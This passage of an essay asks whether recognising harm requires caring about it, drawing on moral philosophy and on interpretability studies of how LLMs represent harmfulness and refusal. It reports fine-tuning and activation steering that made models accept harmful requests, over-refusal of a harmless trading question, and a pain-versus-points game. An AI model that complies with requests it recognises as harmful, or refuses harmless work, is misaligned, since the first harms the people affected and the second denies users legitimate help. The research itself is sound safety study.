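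Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, discusses the philosopher Elisa Aaltola's argument that autistic people have low cognitive and high affective empathy, the reverse of psychopaths. Aaltola concludes that affective empathy is what a moral agent needs. Semler replies that psychopaths might be moral agents who behave badly. They may understand moral concepts but lack the motivation to act on them, or their trouble may come from wider problems in governing their own behaviour. The contrast between autistic people and psychopaths is also less clear than Aaltola's argument needs. Bufalari and Ionta cite a study in which people with Asperger syndrome showed no response to others' pain in the brain's sensory and motor areas, although those areas deal with the physical side of pain more than its unpleasantness.

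Psychopathy is good evidence that people can recognise distress and know its causes without caring about it. It doesn't settle whether they also know what the distress is like, which is the kind of understanding the strong claim is about.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity, keep promises, insult people and betray them exactly as people do, but without feeling empathy or guilt. She argues that they could not be moral agents, meaning beings that act for moral reasons and can answer for what they do. She considers algorithms a partial, real version of moral zombies.

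Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie, which feels nothing, to get off her foot because it is hurting her, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it has never felt pain and so doesn't understand her complaint. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping isn't doing it to spare their arms, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and nothing matters to it. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally; feelings have to supply the motive. The "values" of a system that feels nothing are items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

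Véliz thinks moral agency requires some experience of pleasure and pain, but not of the particular pain in question. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour, for example. Psychopaths aren't a counterexample, because she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, and they may lack something else it requires.

Some of Véliz's argument is dated. She argues that an algorithm can follow only proxies for morality, so one told not to make people cry would wrongly rule out vaccinating children until somebody added an exception. That describes a system of written rules better than a model that has learned from millions of discussions of what parents should do. She also says that people can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with reasons, but users now often change what an assistant does by giving it reasons. Véliz could answer that these aren't reasons *for* the assistant,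 since it doesn't care about anything, but then her whole argument would depend on the link between caring and feeling.

Semler disputes that link. She argues that a robot without consciousness could in principle have every capacity a moral agent needs.

- **The concept of pain.** The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels from the inside.
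- **Responding to reasons.** A man can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. The robot could notice the injury, count it against the short way, and choose differently if the bystander moved.
- **Understanding why an act is wrong.** Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, including following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case. None of them obviously requires feeling.
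- **Motivation.** Many philosophers define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. In that sense the robot could want other people to be well off. With no comforts of its own to protect, it might even have more desires for others than for itself.

Semler also argues that personal experience matters less to understanding harm than people suppose. A woman who has been sad doesn't understand depression just because of that, and may offend a depressed friend by saying she does. Nobody can imagine what an octopus feels, yet people understand that hurting one is wrong. Semler quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like.

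These examples don't fully answer Véliz, because everyone in them has felt something bad, which is all she requires. People may be able to see that hurting an octopus is wrong only because they know what being hurt is like. Semler acknowledges this gap and calls her conclusion partly speculative, because nothing yet exists that has moral understanding without consciousness. She also thinks her opponents should explain what a small amount of feeling adds. One possible explanation is Kahane's view that people learn why pain is bad by feeling it.

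The remaining disagreement is whether a desire without any feeling behind it counts as caring. Semler's answer has the advantage that researchers can test whether harm to someone changes a system's choices in the way she describes. She doesn't claim that current systems would pass. Véliz is also concerned that blaming an algorithm lets the people who designed and deployed it escape blame. This is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it isn't evidence about what the system understands.

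### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, and a refusal looks like a model acting on its recognition of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether harmfulness and refusal are the same thing inside a model. They studied three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

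They read activations at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last token before the reply. The second comes after some fixed markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. At each point they computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused (μ_H) and for harmless requests that it accepted (μ_A). They then scored the activation h of any other request by which average it resembled more:

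s(h) = cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_A)

Here cos is the similarity between two activations. A positive score puts a request with the refused harmful ones.

The models' mistakes are the most informative cases. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a way of trading on financial markets. At the end of the request, harmless requests that the models wrongly refused mostly scored as harmless, and harmful requests that they wrongly accepted mostly scored as harmful. Just before the reply, requests instead scored according to whether the model was going to refuse them. So the models seem to have represented whether a request was harmful at the first point, and whether they would refuse it at the second.

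Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two had a similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to Llama 3's activations made it refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Judging a request harmful therefore contributes to refusal but isn't always enough to produce it.

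To separate the two effects, the researchers asked after the request whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that classified the request as harmful should therefore answer "Certainly", while one that only tended to refuse should answer "No".

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
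|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it tends to change the answer to "Certainly" | Adding it generally leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it tends to change the answer to "No" | Subtracting it generally leaves "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction changed the models' judgement, while the refusal direction changed how they responded. The comparison isn't perfectly even. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the request that came before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole input because it had little effect when added to the request alone.

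Zhao and colleagues then trained the models further until they accepted harmful requests. The models' harmfulness scores for new harmful requests hardly changed. A refusal direction also survived, and adding it still made the models refuse, though slightly less often. The training seems to have changed when the models refuse without removing either representation, so the stable scores don't show that the judgement of harm is deeper than the refusal.

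It is less clear that "harmfulness" here means harm to anyone. The researchers also built a separate direction for each category of forbidden request and used these to try to make Qwen2 judge requests involving hatred, harassment and violence harmless. The directions for that category and for adult content succeeded every time, but the one for political campaigning succeeded only 32% of the time. Developers forbid some adult content and campaigning for reasons other than harm to a victim, so the models may partly be representing what assistants aren't allowed to do. None of these tests would show whether a model cared that the prisoner's order had the wrong name on it.

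Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof and warn that larger models may differ. Two papers from 2026 support the separation between harmfulness and refusal but complicate what it means. *HARC* reports a similar structure in five model families, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* extends the finding to newer models that reason before answering. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the average activations for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart, and the harmfulness and refusal directions had a similarity of 0.16.

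But in that study's panel of four models, refusal clearly depended on harm in only two. Only one of those two results came from intervening on the model. In a third model, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and in the fourth it could have depended on either. One of the steering effects also held in a Qwen model but did not appear elsewhere once the researchers matched steering strength and compared the effect with that of random directions.

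Two other studies compare languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the middle layers of a multilingual model represented harm similarly across languages, though more strongly in English. The change that accompanied a refusal grew much larger in the late layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction throughout. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes safety failures in languages with little training text to how models act, rather than to how they represent harm. These findings count somewhat against the view that the written record is the main obstacle, since models apparently recognise harmful requests even in those languages. However, recognising a standard harmful request is easier than recognising a harm that only the speakers of a language have described.

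### Trading points against pain

Refusals may reflect learned rules, so another approach is to test whether worse outcomes change a model's choices more. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, using nine models that are now well out of date. They told each model to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. They also told it that choosing 3 would cause it momentary pain, and varied the stated intensity from 1 to 10. When the instructions didn't mention pain, every model chose 3 in all 50 trials.

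The researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices:

P(choosing 3) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

Here x is the intensity of the pain, and a negative β₁ means the model gives up the points more often as the pain gets worse. The chance of choosing 3 falls to one half at x = −β₀/β₁. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ went from mostly taking the points to mostly giving them up once the pain passed some level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain.

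The results were more erratic when words instead of numbers described the pain. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "intense" pain but chose the points again when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of trials with "extremely intense" pain but in only 8% with "excruciating" pain, which people would presumably consider at least as bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid severe pain but never to gain pleasure.

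Keeling and colleagues based the game on animal studies, in which a creature's willingness to put up with cold for better food is some evidence that it feels something. They don't treat their game as a test of sentience. The inference from an animal's choices to its feelings rests partly on how much its nervous system resembles a human one. It is weaker for language models, which are made of different material and organised differently. Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models have a graded representation of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate. In the later button task, Tagliabue and colleagues steered models with a pain direction instead of just mentioning pain, but the changes in the models' choices didn't depend on any promise of relief.

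The game provides little evidence about caring for others, since the pain supposedly fell on the model itself. A closer test would give the points to the model and the pain to a stranger. If a model gave up more points as the stranger's pain increased, regardless of how the researchers described the pain, harm to someone else would be affecting its choices in the way Semler's account requires.

### A gap in understanding or a missing motive

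People often recognise a harm and do nothing about it. The clerk who noticed the wrong name on the prisoner's order might have noticed it a month earlier and put the file back. People would say that he didn't care enough or was afraid of his superior, not that he didn't understand what was happening to the prisoner.

A model's failure to act can have other causes, and researchers can often tell them apart. They could ask the assistant that draws up a timetable keeping a prisoner alone for 23 hours a day whether such isolation harms people. If its answer is yes and it then produces a kinder timetable, it had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. If its answer is yes but it produces the same timetable, it either didn't treat the harm as a reason to change the timetable or gave it less weight than following the instruction. If its answer is yes but it can't explain why, or fails to recognise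 that sending the man to an empty wing would have the same effect, it doesn't fully understand the harm.

The models that Zhao and colleagues studied are closest to the second case. They represented some requests as harmful and accepted them anyway. The direction that represented harmfulness also governed their answers when the researchers asked about harm, so the information was available for more than one purpose. To the modest extent that such a test can show, the models understood, in the ordinary sense of the word, that the requests were harmful.

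The comparison with psychopathy has limits. A psychopath pursues his own aims at other people's expense, whereas a small assistant that accepts a harmful request may have no aim beyond completing the task, and may have learned imperfectly when to refuse. Developers can change that response with more training, but a psychopath's indifference seems to be a lasting feature of his character.

A model can also refuse a request without caring about the harm. The model that wouldn't discuss strangling options had represented the request as harmless, so it wasn't protecting anyone. A model could refuse every forbidden request and still plan the prisoner's isolation, because no rule mentioned it. A model would show better evidence of concern if it raised the harm unprompted, gave it more weight the worse it was, and did so even when this interfered with the task. Sonnet 4.5's strong preference against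 helping to defraud elderly people is some evidence of such concern, though developers train models to avoid fraud.

The evidence from people and from these small models suggests that it is possible to recognise harm without being moved by it. The strong claim that understanding harm requires caring about it may still be true of someone who feels another person's suffering as Bildad feels Job's, but nobody has shown that a model feels suffering in this way. A developer who teaches a model more about how people suffer therefore can't assume that it will take more care not to hurt them, because the same knowledge would help it comfort a widow or work out how to frighten her into handing over her savings.
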